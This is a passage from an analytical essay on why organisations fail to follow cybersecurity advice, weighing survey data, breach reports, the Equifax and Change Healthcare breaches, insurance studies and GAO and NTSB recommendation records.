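In another interview, a large manufacturer said its machines relied on old software that would not meet the Cyber Essentials standard, the same problem the office firm had in its warehouse. It would have to replace working machinery to comply. A medium-sized retailer or wholesaler bought a new customer database even though the respondent had pointed out that it did not support multi-factor authentication. That firm could have chosen a different product, so its case looks more like a decision that security mattered less than other features.

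Even among businesses that recalled some government guidance, 46% said they had done nothing in response, up from 39% a year earlier. Another 38% said they had changed something because of it.

Respondents also did not always know the answers. Although they were the people most responsible for security, 18% did not know whether their firm held any of the main security certificates, and 22% did not know whether it had insurance against cyber attacks. An honest respondent who doesn't know whether the firm is insured may also not know how many old accounts still have administrator rights.

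The survey covered AI for the first time. About 31% of businesses were using it, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The 24% understates how common these practices are among businesses already using AI if those only considering it have little reason to prepare yet. If the next survey repeats the question, the results will show roughly how many businesses carried out their plans.

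### What a breach costs the firm that reports it

Firms in the same survey reported what their most disruptive breach or attack of the year had cost them. The median was £0, and three-quarters of firms reported £200 or less. The 95th percentile was £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses.

These numbers are low partly because the survey includes failed attacks, such as fraudulent emails that nobody answered. Of the affected businesses, 72% said they needed no time to recover, and 19% suffered an outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files. Among that 19%, the median cost was £560 and the 95th percentile was £15,000.

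A survey of this size can also easily miss rare, very large losses. Suppose that each year one large firm in 200 loses £10 million to an attack. There is about a 46% chance that none of the 155 large firms in the sample had such a loss. If one did, its loss would add roughly £10,000 to the unweighted average across the 952 businesses that gave a cost, but would barely change the median or the 95th percentile. DSIT and the Home Office stopped publishing the average this year because a few large losses made it unreliable, and because readers might be able to identify a firm whose loss dominated it. The survey also could not include firms that went bankrupt after an attack.

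Insurance claims have the opposite bias, because firms claim only when their losses are large enough to be worth claiming. The American telecoms company Verizon (2026) reports that insurable losses in cyber claims rose from about $60,000 to about $100,000 between 2019 and 2024.

For a firm deciding what to spend, the expected loss matters more than the median, and it depends heavily on rare disasters. The survey therefore can't show that ignoring the advice is a sound decision, though it helps explain why a manager might think so. In most years, most firms that neglect a precaution will lose little or nothing, and they can't tell from their own experience that they were lucky. The answers also leave out what customers lose when thieves take their data. A cost of £0 to the firm may mean that the breach did no harm, as the poor-advice explanation suggests, or that the harm fell on somebody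 else.

### How much of a firm zero trust covers

Gartner (2024), a research firm that sells advice on zero-trust projects, reports that about 63% of organisations worldwide have fully or partly implemented a "zero-trust strategy". It surveyed 303 security leaders in the last three months of 2023, all at organisations that had begun to implement zero trust or were planning to. If the 63% is a share of these 303, it leaves out every organisation with no interest in the idea, and the true worldwide figure is lower.

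Organisations may also report a strategy as implemented when it covers only part of their systems. Gartner analyst John Watts said that for most organisations the strategy addresses half or less of their systems and data and reduces their overall risk by a quarter or less. In the survey, 16% of respondents said it would cover three-quarters or more, and 11% expected it to cover less than a tenth. These figures describe planned coverage, so a firm that plans to cover half its systems may so far have covered only a few.

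If 63 of 100 equal-sized firms had each finished implementing zero trust on half their systems, it would protect just under a third of the systems across all 100 firms, but a headline could still truthfully report 63% adoption. That figure would overstate protection even more if respondents took "zero-trust strategy" to mean a plan, which is how Rose and colleagues define a zero trust architecture.

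When Gartner asked organisations for their main reason for pursuing zero trust, 56% said that it is cited as an industry best practice. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations adopt what a properly run organisation is expected to have. Organisations that adopt a practice for this reason may still implement it fully. Stronger evidence of superficial adoption is Gartner's finding that organisations which believe zero trust is a best practice are unsure which practices it consists of.

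A narrow scope can be sensible. Watts considers scope the most important decision in the project. A firm that applies zero trust to its customer records but not to its canteen's ordering system has probably spent its money well. Some of the gap between 63% and full coverage is therefore deliberate. To find out how much, researchers would have to ask each firm what it left out and why.

### Permissions that nobody uses

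Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) draws on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations that rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Microsoft used records of account activity to compare the permissions each identity held with the permissions it used. An identity is either a person's account or a "workload identity" belonging to a program, script or virtual machine. On average, identities used 1% of the permissions they held.

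Microsoft had a commercial interest in reporting a striking number, because the report promotes its product for finding and removing unused permissions. The report ends by inviting readers to request a trial and assess their own risk. The 500 assessments may well have come from firms already interested in such a product, in which case they would not be typical. The figures are also more than three years old, and cloud systems have changed a great deal since.

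The 1% figure depends partly on how many permissions exist. Microsoft counted over 40,000 across the main cloud platforms. An administrator with full access to a platform with 15,000 permissions would use 1% of them if she used 150, which would be a lot for one person. If the platform then added 5,000 permissions for new services, she would receive them automatically and her figure would fall to 0.75%, even though her firm's security practices had not got worse.

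Two of Microsoft's other findings don't have this weakness. More than half of identities were super administrators, with access to everything, and more than 60% had used none of their permissions in the last 90 days. If the average of 1% includes these inactive accounts, the active ones used about 2.5% of their permissions. Least privilege plainly isn't working in such a system.

The British 73% and Microsoft's 1% can both be true, because the same firm can produce both kinds of figure. A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, only five of whom have administrator rights. Its IT manager correctly tells Ipsos that the firm restricts those rights to specific users. The firm also runs 1,000 programs and scripts in the cloud, ten for every employee, which is the ratio Microsoft found. The developers gave 500 of these programs full rights because that was the quickest way to make them work. Of the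 firm's 1,100 identities, 505 are therefore super administrators, or 46%. The manager's answer covered only the employees, who make up less than 10% of the identities.

The populations also differ. The British figure mostly describes very small firms, many of which rent no cloud servers, while Microsoft assessed organisations with enough cloud systems to warrant an assessment. The two figures show that a firm can satisfy a reasonable survey question about least privilege while falling far short of it, and that the largest part of the problem may lie in systems the respondent didn't consider. The capability explanation predicts this. The figures don't show that firms lied. Incentives are also involved, because the developers saved time by granting full rights, much as Anderson's Windows developers did.

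A permission that goes unused for a long time may still be needed. A program that restores lost files may do nothing for two years and then become essential to the company's survival. A permission needed only for the annual accounts will look idle in most 90-day periods. Removing permissions also costs the firm money immediately. If one removal in 1,000 later breaks something, and each breakage costs £2,000 to fix, then removing 10,000 idle permissions costs £20,000 on average, plus the time spent removing them. An IT manager may also get much more blame for a removal that stops payroll than credit for one that prevents a theft.

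Microsoft's answer is to grant the riskier permissions on demand, for a limited time. Someone who prepares the annual accounts can then request a permission once a year, instead of always holding one that a thief could use. This answers the objection well for most idle permissions, because the job may need them occasionally but not permanently. It works less well in an emergency, when the system that approves requests may be down. Firms therefore have reason to keep a few super administrator accounts ready and watch them closely, but not to give half of all identities that much access.

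Newer figures suggest that permissions are also slow to repair once a problem is found. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a digest of the company's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*, looked at the cloud accounts of third parties, the outside firms that supply other organisations with services and software. Only 23% of these firms had completely fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication, although half of the individual problems of this kind were resolved within a month. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

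The incentive explanation alone doesn't easily account for this difference, because the harm from a stolen supplier account falls largely on the same customers in both cases. The type of work explains it better. An administrator can often require multi-factor authentication by changing one setting, but to correct a permission she has to find out what the account needs. Customers may also ask suppliers specifically about multi-factor authentication and never about permissions. In that case, suppliers would first fix what customers can easily check, as the symbolic-adoption explanation predicts.

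### Known flaws and the time it takes to fix them

Reports and measurements are most directly comparable for software updates, because both concern how quickly updates are installed. In the British survey, 34% of all businesses and 73% of large ones had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days.

The measurements come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combined scans of more than 13,000 organisations. They cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed in a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Firms have good reason to fix these flaws first, and US federal agencies are required to. Verizon counted a flaw as fully fixed only when the organisation had patched every copy of it that the scanners found. The share of partly fixed flaws below is what remains after subtracting the other two shares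 from 100%.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws partly fixed | 50% | 58% |
| Flaws not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws in the median organisation | 11 | 16 |

Verizon's median of 43 days understates how long organisations take to fix flaws. Only 26% of the flaws were fully fixed, and a median for all of them could not be known until at least half were, so the figure must cover only the fixed ones. Even those typically took about three times as long as the 14 days that most large British firms set as their policy. The two figures cover different organisations, and Verizon's come from many countries. But Verizon's organisations were running scanners, which many firms do not, so they were probably better equipped than average. A 14-day policy is evidently poor evidence that a firm fixes flaws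 within 14 days.

However, the 26% figure understates how much firms repaired. Verizon also tracked individual copies of each flaw, using more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. In the 2025 data, 35% of copies were still open after 28 days, and that share eventually levelled off at about 9%. So firms closed some 91% of copies but fully fixed only about a quarter of flaws. Both figures can be right if firms have many copies of each flaw. For example, if each copy independently has a 91% chance of repair, a firm with 14 copies has about a 27% chance of repairing them all (0.91¹⁴). This is only an illustration, because real copies aren't independent and the two datasets overlap only in part.

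*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), a Qualys researcher's account of the same data, gives a median of 9 days from detection to repair, which has not changed and is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days. Abbasi doesn't reconcile the two figures, but they probably measure different things. For example, a firm with a flaw on 200 laptops may patch half of them by day 9 but not reach the last one until day 43 because an employee took it on parental leave.

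Abbasi attributes the worse results to the work growing faster than the effort. The number of copies in the data rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations hardly changed. In 2025, organisations closed 63.7 million copies before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of copies grew by 78%, so the share closed before listing fell from 17% to 12%.

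This is some of the best evidence for the capability explanation, because a firm that had stopped caring, or had only pretended to care, would not be closing more copies every year. Verizon adds that 60% to 70% of copies were still open after a week in every year, regardless of the volume of work or how well developed the organisation's process was. Verizon suggests that this may be close to a limit on how fast people can test, approve and install updates.

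Abbasi goes further and says that only automated repair can close the gap, and that more staff, tools or process could not. Qualys sells products for this work, and its own data are evidence against the stronger claim. Organisations closed about 38 million copies within 28 days in the 2022 data and about 343 million in the 2025 data, nine times as many. The share still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 35%, although it was 27% in 2024. Capacity can therefore grow, but organisations did not expand it fast enough in 2025. The records do not show whether they were unable to expand it or chose not to pay for more. Firms might have bought more if they had borne more of the harm from unpatched flaws.

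Leaving a flaw unpatched can also be a sensible choice. In February 2026 the catalogue listed 1,526 flaws, and Verizon's data showed attackers using 991 of them during the previous twelve months. Once a flaw has gone unused for about a year, attackers are about as likely to return to it as they are to start using one that has never been exploited. A firm with too few people could reasonably leave such a flaw for later, but that choice would count as a failure in the 26% figure.

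Nearly half of the 991 flaws were under attack almost every day, and four-fifths of that group had been publicly known since before 2024. Exploiting a flaw has become the most common way for attackers to breach an organisation. Poor advice can excuse a firm for ignoring flaws that are rarely attacked, but not for leaving open one that attackers have used daily for two years.

### Devices that are on no list

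A scanner can find a flaw only on a machine it reaches, so patching figures leave out machines the organisation has forgotten. An asset inventory is supposed to prevent this, but of the three old measures it is the one organisations least often report having. In the survey, 29% of British businesses and 70% of large ones reported having a list of critical assets, which is much less than a complete inventory. The survey also doesn't show whether those lists are accurate.

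A firm can test its device list with a scan, but the scan will miss devices too. Suppose the list has 350 devices, the scan finds 400, and 280 appear in both. The firm adds the 120 devices missing from its list and now has 470. It can also estimate how many devices both methods missed. The original list contained 280 of the 400 scanned devices, or 70%. If it also contained 70% of the devices that the scan missed, then its 350 entries are 70% of the true total, which is 500, and 30 devices are still unlisted. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

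The real number is probably higher than 500. The method assumes that devices missing from the list are as easy to scan as any others, but an old phone in a drawer is hard both to list and to scan. Comparing the list with purchase records or company email logins would find some devices that a network scan cannot.

An incomplete device list distorts patching figures, as it did the office firm's count of administrator accounts. If the firm had relied on its original list and patched 91% of the instances of a flaw on listed devices, it would have reported 91%. The true figure would have been 64% if the flaw were spread evenly across all 500 devices and nobody patched the unlisted ones.

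## Breach investigations and the evidence that the measures work

If unpatched flaws and unlisted devices rarely lead to harm, the firms that ignored the advice were right, as the poor-advice explanation holds. Investigators have reconstructed a few breaches closely enough to identify which missing precaution let the attackers in. Insurers and researchers have compared the precautions of firms that suffered attacks with those of firms that did not.

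### How breaches begin

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. For about 20,000 of them, Verizon looked at how the attacker first got in, leaving out breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their own access.

| How the attacker first got in | 2025 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
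| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Using stolen credentials, such as passwords | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | Not listed separately | 6% |

Pretexting means deceiving someone in a live exchange, for example by phoning the IT help desk and pretending to be an employee who has lost her password. Verizon added it to the list this year, so some breaches that would once have counted under stolen credentials now count as pretexting. Under the old method, the share for credentials would have been 16%, so the change of method accounts for three points of the nine-point drop.

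Attackers also use credentials after they get inside. Credentials were used at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method in the comparison. An attacker who gets in through an unpatched website may still need an administrator's password to reach the customer database.

Some of the rise in exploited flaws may also come from how Verizon gathers its data. This year it collected more cases in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns. A gang that uses one flaw against 300 organisations adds 300 breaches to the count, whereas 300 separate password thefts are harder to find. But the figures predate Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that is unusually good at exploiting flaws. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* suggests that exploited flaws could account for a larger share of breaches in future reports.

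Verizon also offers some support for least privilege. It examined 157 techniques, listed in a public catalogue, that attackers use to steal passwords or gain more powerful accounts. The catalogue includes tighter control of permissions among the recommended defences for about 65% of them, and patching for only about 10%. These percentages are shares of techniques rather than attacks, and they reflect what experts recommend, not how often the defences work.

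### Equifax, 2017

In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of more than 145 million Americans from Equifax, one of the three big American companies that compile credit histories. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* reconstructs the theft from interviews and more than 45,000 pages of documents.

Equifax had endorsed fast patching. A policy it adopted in April 2015 gave the IT department 48 hours to install a critical update. Its two main rivals allowed more time, with TransUnion giving a week for emergency updates and Experian giving 15 days for the most serious flaws in systems that outsiders could reach.

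Six months later, Equifax's own auditors found more than 8,500 flaws with overdue patches, most of them over 90 days old. They also found that the company had no complete inventory of its systems, and that it relied on an "honor system" to confirm that staff had installed patches. Managers promised a complete inventory by 30 June 2017. The events of that year then unfolded as follows:

1. On 8 March, the US government's computer emergency team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building web applications. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, and instructions for exploiting it were already online.
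2. On 9 March, Equifax's security staff sent the warning to more than 400 employees, with an instruction to patch within 48 hours. The developer who knew that the company's online dispute site used Struts was not on the mailing list. The developer's manager was, but did not forward the message.
3. On 14 March, the security team installed rules to block attacks on the flaw, and these stopped many attempts the same day. The team also scanned for vulnerable copies of Struts. The scanning tool did not search the right folders, so it found nothing, and the team assumed there was nothing to find.
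4. On 13 May, attackers got in through the dispute site. They found usernames and passwords that employees had saved, unencrypted, in a shared folder, and used them to open other databases.
5. On 29 July, staff replaced an expired security certificate that the company needed in order to inspect the dispute site's encrypted traffic. They almost immediately noticed suspicious traffic to an address in China, and they took the site offline the next day.
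6. In August, Equifax finally installed the patch.

According to the Senate subcommittee, the certificate had expired eight months earlier. A parallel House investigation put the gap in monitoring at 19 months, TechTarget reported. By either figure, Equifax had lost the ability to monitor this traffic well before the attack began. The Republican staff report from the 14-month House investigation called the breach "entirely preventable", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

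Several measures that Equifax neglected would have helped at some point in this sequence. With an inventory, the security team would have known that the dispute site used Struts and that the empty scan was therefore wrong. Equifax had promised an inventory by 30 June, but even on time it would have come too late, because the attackers had by then been inside for seven weeks. Least privilege would have confined the attackers to the dispute site, or at least slowed them down. Equifax told the subcommittee that it had deliberately left its systems open to one another to make the business run more efficiently.

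The evidence supports more than one explanation. The manager who ran the team tracking threats said it lacked the staff and technology to make patching routine. According to an internal document from August 2017, the company could not fix its patching problems without replacing old software. Both fit the capability explanation. But the chief information officer, who oversaw the people installing patches, called patching a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him. The subcommittee found no case in which Equifax had taken action against an employee for breaking its security policies.

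Equifax also had weak incentives to protect consumers' data. It earned much of its money from lenders and other businesses, while the stolen data described consumers, most of whom had not chosen to deal with the company. But TransUnion and Experian were in the same business and both kept an inventory, so the incentives all three shared can't explain why Equifax did worse.

Equifax's rivals also found the flaw much faster. TransUnion began patching within days. Experian hired a security firm to look for Struts, found a vulnerable server and took it offline. This is good evidence that an inventory helps a firm find its flaws, but weaker evidence that the inventories prevented a breach, because the subcommittee found no sign that anyone had tried to use the flaw against either company.

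The failure also looks more obvious in hindsight than it did in March 2017. About five critical flaws appeared each day that year, and the Struts flaw was one of them. Two Equifax managers said that people at other companies had told them the same thing could have happened there.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare handles payments and insurance claims for American doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer, bought it for $13 billion in 2022. UnitedHealth required multi-factor authentication throughout the company. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) found that Change had used articles on its website in 2021 and 2022 to urge health providers to take security seriously. In another article, published in November 2023, three months before criminals broke into its systems, Change advised radiology departments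 to adopt zero trust.

The public account of this breach is less reliable than the one for Equifax because it comes mostly from UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, who testified to the US Senate, and from states that are suing the company. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Change denied all of Nebraska's allegations. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Court Allows Attorney General Hilgers’ Case Against Change Healthcare to Proceed* (2025) reports that a judge let that case go ahead in November 2025, but she ruled only that the state's allegations were sufficient.

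Nebraska alleges that on 11 February 2024 someone posted the username and password of a low-level customer support employee in a Telegram chat group known for selling stolen logins, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Witty (2024) testified to senators that criminals used a stolen login the next day on a website that let staff reach their work computers remotely. The site lacked multi-factor authentication. The criminals then moved to other systems and copied data. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit against Change Healthcare* (2026) alleges that they also created administrator accounts, and that nobody noticed them for ten days.

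On 21 February the attackers encrypted Change's systems and demanded a ransom. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres to contain the attack, which held up payments to doctors and hospitals across the country. It paid the attackers $22 million. By late April it had also advanced more than $6.5 billion to health providers in early payments and interest-free loans. Change eventually estimated that the breach affected 192.7 million people, according to the Iowa Attorney General's complaint.

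A second login step would probably have stopped the criminals from getting in with that password. They might still have got in later, because the group was also known for posing as IT staff to trick employees into revealing their logins.

At the time of the hearing, UnitedHealth was still trying to understand why the server lacked the extra protection, according to MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024). Witty said that Change was a 40-year-old company with several generations of technology, and that UnitedHealth could not verify its security practices before the purchase. This fits the capability explanation, since a company that buys many old systems will overlook some of them. But UnitedHealth had owned Change for more than a year by then and, having paid $13 billion for it, could afford to check its remote logins. UnitedHealth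 evidently had no reliable way to find where staff had not applied its rule.

In his testimony, Witty supported mandatory minimum security standards for health care, along with funding and training for institutions that need help meeting them. A company gives up little by supporting such measures after a breach, especially if it has already had to rebuild its systems.

### Why a list of victims is not enough

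Investigators looked into Equifax and Change because both had suffered a breach. Many other firms presumably had incomplete inventories or unprotected logins in the same years but weren't breached, so they weren't investigated. Even a large collection of breach reports leaves out such firms. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake its percentages for probabilities. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches, for example, but this doesn't mean that a firm has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

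Suppose that 60% of breached firms lack two-factor login. This is weak evidence that two-factor login works if 53% of all firms lack it, as in the British survey, because the victims are then not very different from firms in general. Out of 10,000 firms, 5,300 would lack it and 4,700 would have it. If 100 firms suffer a breach, 60 of them lack it and 40 have it. The risk is therefore 1.13% without two-factor login and 0.85% with it, so firms without it are only about 1.3 times as likely to suffer a breach.

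Even this comparison can mislead, because firms that take a precaution differ in other ways from firms that don't. In the invented figures below, two-factor login halves the risk for both large and small firms. But attackers prefer large firms, which are also much more likely to use two-factor login.

| | Firms | Breached | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, with two-factor login | 900 | 45 | 5% |
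| Large, without it | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Small, with two-factor login | 3,800 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Small, without it | 5,200 | 52 | 1% |
| All firms with it | 4,700 | 64 | 1.4% |
| All firms without it | 5,300 | 62 | 1.2% |

Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that two-factor login makes firms slightly less safe. Comparisons like this can also make a precaution look more effective than it is, because firms with good security staff tend to take many precautions at once, and each gets some of the credit for the others.

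### What eighteen studies found

Researchers can do better by comparing the precautions of firms with and without breaches. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 such studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities. They included only studies of real systems facing real attackers that measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. Because the studies used different methods, Woods and Seymour mainly looked for precautions that repeatedly ranked highly.

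The two that did were reducing the "attack surface", meaning the number of places where an attacker could try to get in, and installing security updates quickly. Firms reduce the attack surface by closing unused network connections and switching off features they don't need, which is called hardening. On updates, the insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running "end-of-life" software, which its maker no longer updates, were 3.69 times more likely.

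The insurance broker Marsh tested eleven precautions by comparing firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Each figure below is how many times more likely a claim was among firms that answered no than among those that answered yes.

| Precaution, as the firm reported it | How many times more likely a claim was without it |
| --- | --- |
| Hardening techniques | 5.58 |
| Management of privileged accounts | 2.92 |
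| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Privileged account management, which is close to least privilege, ranked second of the eleven. An IBM study was less favourable, ranking identity and access management only twelfth among the factors associated with cheaper breaches. The review reports no separate result for asset inventories or zero trust, so the case for inventories is indirect and rests on their use in patching and hardening.

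Multi-factor authentication came last of the eleven measures in Marsh's study, which is surprising because it did well in other studies. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. A study of Google accounts found that a login prompt on the user's device prevented 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of attacks aimed at particular people.

Woods and Seymour suggest that firms lose much of the benefit of a second login step because they roll it out inconsistently. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose criminals have working passwords for 20 different accounts at a firm, and a second step stops 99% of attempts on the accounts it covers. Without the second step, the criminals are certain to get in. If it covers every account, they have about an 18% chance of getting into at least one. If it covers 95% of accounts, and the 20 passwords are a random selection, the chance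 is about 71%. Missing one account in twenty therefore means that the second step reduces the firm's risk by less than a third. Change had a gap of this kind, since its website didn't require a second step.

They also offer other explanations. Marsh's clients may be large firms that face more skilled attackers. Marsh also tested each precaution separately, without allowing for differences in size or in other precautions, so the ranking could partly reflect those differences. A study of ransomware victims supports this concern. Of those with multi-factor authentication, 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help a firm restore its files, so the difference probably reflects better security in general.

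A company's size can predict abuse of its network far better than its security does. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and websites that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Dozens of indicators of its security explained only another 3%.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm carries out a precaution matters more than whether the precaution is in place, and that laws requiring specific precautions are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. They would rather governments helped firms carry out precautions, for example by publishing catalogues of exploited flaws, as CISA does.

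The first half of this conclusion fits the evidence on multi-factor authentication. It fits less well with the strongest result in the review, because Marsh's figure of 5.58 comes from a yes-or-no question about whether firms use "hardening techniques". Either the answer to that question is informative after all, or it mostly identifies firms that are good at security in general.

The conclusion about laws goes further than the studies can support. They compared firms that took different precautions, and most did not test what happens when a government makes firms change. The evidence suggests that a law would achieve little if firms could satisfy it by answering yes on a form. A law that required firms to protect every remote login, and was enforced through inspections, might do much better. Trials of mandates and default settings are better evidence of what laws could achieve.

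Much of this research comes from companies with something to sell. Microsoft and Google tested their own login systems and were unlikely to publish a finding that those systems didn't work. Insurers and brokers produced most of the rest. Woods and Seymour also had ties to an insurer, though their article reports no conflict of interest. An insurer that assesses each customer's risk may prefer individual judgement to fixed rules. In the companies' defence, Woods and Seymour compare the findings to a health-care company's research recommending fresh air and exercise, because the precautions that came out best are mostly routine maintenance that a firm's own IT staff can do using free public guidance.

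### Advice that did not survive testing

Some accepted advice did deserve to be ignored. For years, many organisations made employees change their passwords every few months, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina tested this on more than 7,700 old accounts. For 17% of them, anyone who knew the previous password could work out the next one in fewer than five guesses, because people make small, predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 with a 2. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017 and prohibited them in its 2025 guidelines. It still requires a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

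Phishing training also had little effect in a large trial that Grant Ho and colleagues published in 2025, with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails. Some employees who fell for one immediately received training, in various forms, while a control group received none. The training reduced later failures by less than two percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent very little time on the training pages, which may be the main reason the training had so little effect.

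The trial measured clicks on fake emails rather than real breaches, and training may have other benefits, such as teaching employees to report suspicious messages. But the result is far from what advocates of training expect. Martin-Vegue's appendix to the Verizon report, for example, describes an imaginary hospital where monthly phishing tests and continuous training cut the share of staff who click from 28% to 8% in six months.

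The trial is also a reason to distrust Marsh's ranking, which put training ahead of multi-factor authentication. Firms that train their staff probably take other precautions too, and it is hard to separate the effects by comparing insurance claims. A randomised trial can separate them because it assigns the training by chance.

These two cases fit one part of Herley's argument, that experts keep recommending measures that take up users' time and achieve little, but they fit badly with the idea that organisations neglect advice because it is poor. Forced password changes were common for years, and Verizon calls training with simulated phishing emails "quite ubiquitous" in security programmes. There is much better evidence for hardening and prompt patching, but firms often leave them unfinished. An administrator can force password changes with one setting, and a manager can buy a training course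 and show an auditor who completed it. Finding and closing every unnecessary way into a network takes continuous skilled work, and an auditor can't confirm it from a certificate.

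## Recommendations followed over decades by auditors and investigators

Two American public bodies log every recommendation they make and record what came of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Neither can force anyone to follow its advice. Their records are a fairer sample than cases like Equifax, which make it seem that organisations usually ignore safety advice. Equifax's auditors warned it about late patches a year and a half before the data theft, but few outsiders would have heard of the warning if the theft had not followed.

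### Four recommendations in five

As of fiscal year 2026, agencies had carried out 78% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, leaving about a fifth undone and falling just short of GAO's 80% target, according to its *Performance* page. The rate appears to have risen from 70% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, but GAO switched to the five-year window in 2025, which may explain part of the rise.

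Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's cybersecurity audits, said in a GAO podcast (2026) that an agency must demonstrate a fix before GAO counts it. This makes the implementation rate better evidence than a survey answer. But the rate is also one of GAO's own performance measures, which gives GAO a reason to recommend things that agencies can finish.

According to the latest count on GAO's *Cybersecurity* page, of the roughly 4,400 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010, there were more than 730, about one in six, that agencies had not yet fully implemented in February 2026. GAO considered 48 of those to be priorities.

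Older counts differ widely depending on which recommendations they include. SecurityWeek's *Majority of GAO’s Cybersecurity Recommendations Not Implemented by Federal Agencies* covers only the 335 public recommendations about a comprehensive national strategy. HSToday reported on a larger group, about securing federal systems and information, and agencies had implemented a much larger share of those.

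| GAO's cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 | Number | Share implemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, by February 2026 | Over 4,400 | About 83% |
| In public reports, by May 2024 | 1,610 | 65% |
| In public reports, on securing federal systems | Over 700 | About 80% |
| In public reports, on national strategy, by December 2022 | 335 | 43% |

The total for all recommendations evidently includes many that GAO does not publish, such as technical fixes that would help an attacker. Subtracting the second row from the first suggests that agencies carry out roughly nine in ten of the unpublished recommendations, though the two counts are almost two years apart. Auditors often tell agencies about such problems before the audit ends. During a review that produced hundreds of recommendations, State Department officials acted on many right away, according to GAO (2026). A technician can correct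 a wrong setting in an afternoon, without the agreement among several agencies that a national strategy needs.

The NTSB's long-run rate is similar. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) reported that, by the end of 2006, the organisations it advised had implemented 82% of the more than 12,100 recommendations it had made since 1967. The NTSB has now issued more than 15,800. In 2025, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, it closed 67 with an acceptable response and 9 with an unacceptable one. Those counts exclude recommendations that are still open.

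Some recipients do worse than the average. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that, of the recommendations made to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000, the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash. Replacing a recommendation can obscure a long delay. ISHN describes a 2004 rail recommendation that the NTSB closed only because it had issued a new version in 2019, which was still open.

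Anyone who reads only a list of open recommendations will underestimate how quickly agencies carry out most of the advice they get. Suppose an auditor makes 100 recommendations a year, and agencies carry out 80 of them in six months and the other 20 in ten years. At any time, about 40 quick cases and 200 slow ones are open. Slow cases make up five-sixths of the list, even though agencies carry out four-fifths of the recommendations within six months.

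GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), sent to the Secretary of Homeland Security in July, reported that the department had implemented 86% of GAO's recommendations from five years earlier. But it had implemented only five of its 39 priority recommendations in the previous 14 months. GAO chooses priority recommendations for their importance from those still open, so few of them are easy to implement.

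These totals are evidence against a strong version of the symbolic-adoption explanation, in which organisations agree to advice and then routinely do nothing. They are consistent with a weaker version, because the advice is specific and the auditor comes back to check. The totals are weaker evidence about measures like least privilege, which require ongoing work. An agency can remove 50 unnecessary administrator accounts, get the recommendation closed and have 50 new ones three years later.

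### Automatic brakes for trains, 1969 to 2020

Positive train control stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, receives signals and speed limits by radio, and continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the train is about to pass a red signal or enter a curve too fast, the computer warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

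In August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. In response, the NTSB recommended work towards automatic train control, and repeated the advice after later crashes. In 1990 it put the measure on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements.

The main obstacle was cost. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, told Congress in 1994 and again in 2004 that the safety benefits would not cover the costs. Freight railways, which would have to pay most of them, agreed.

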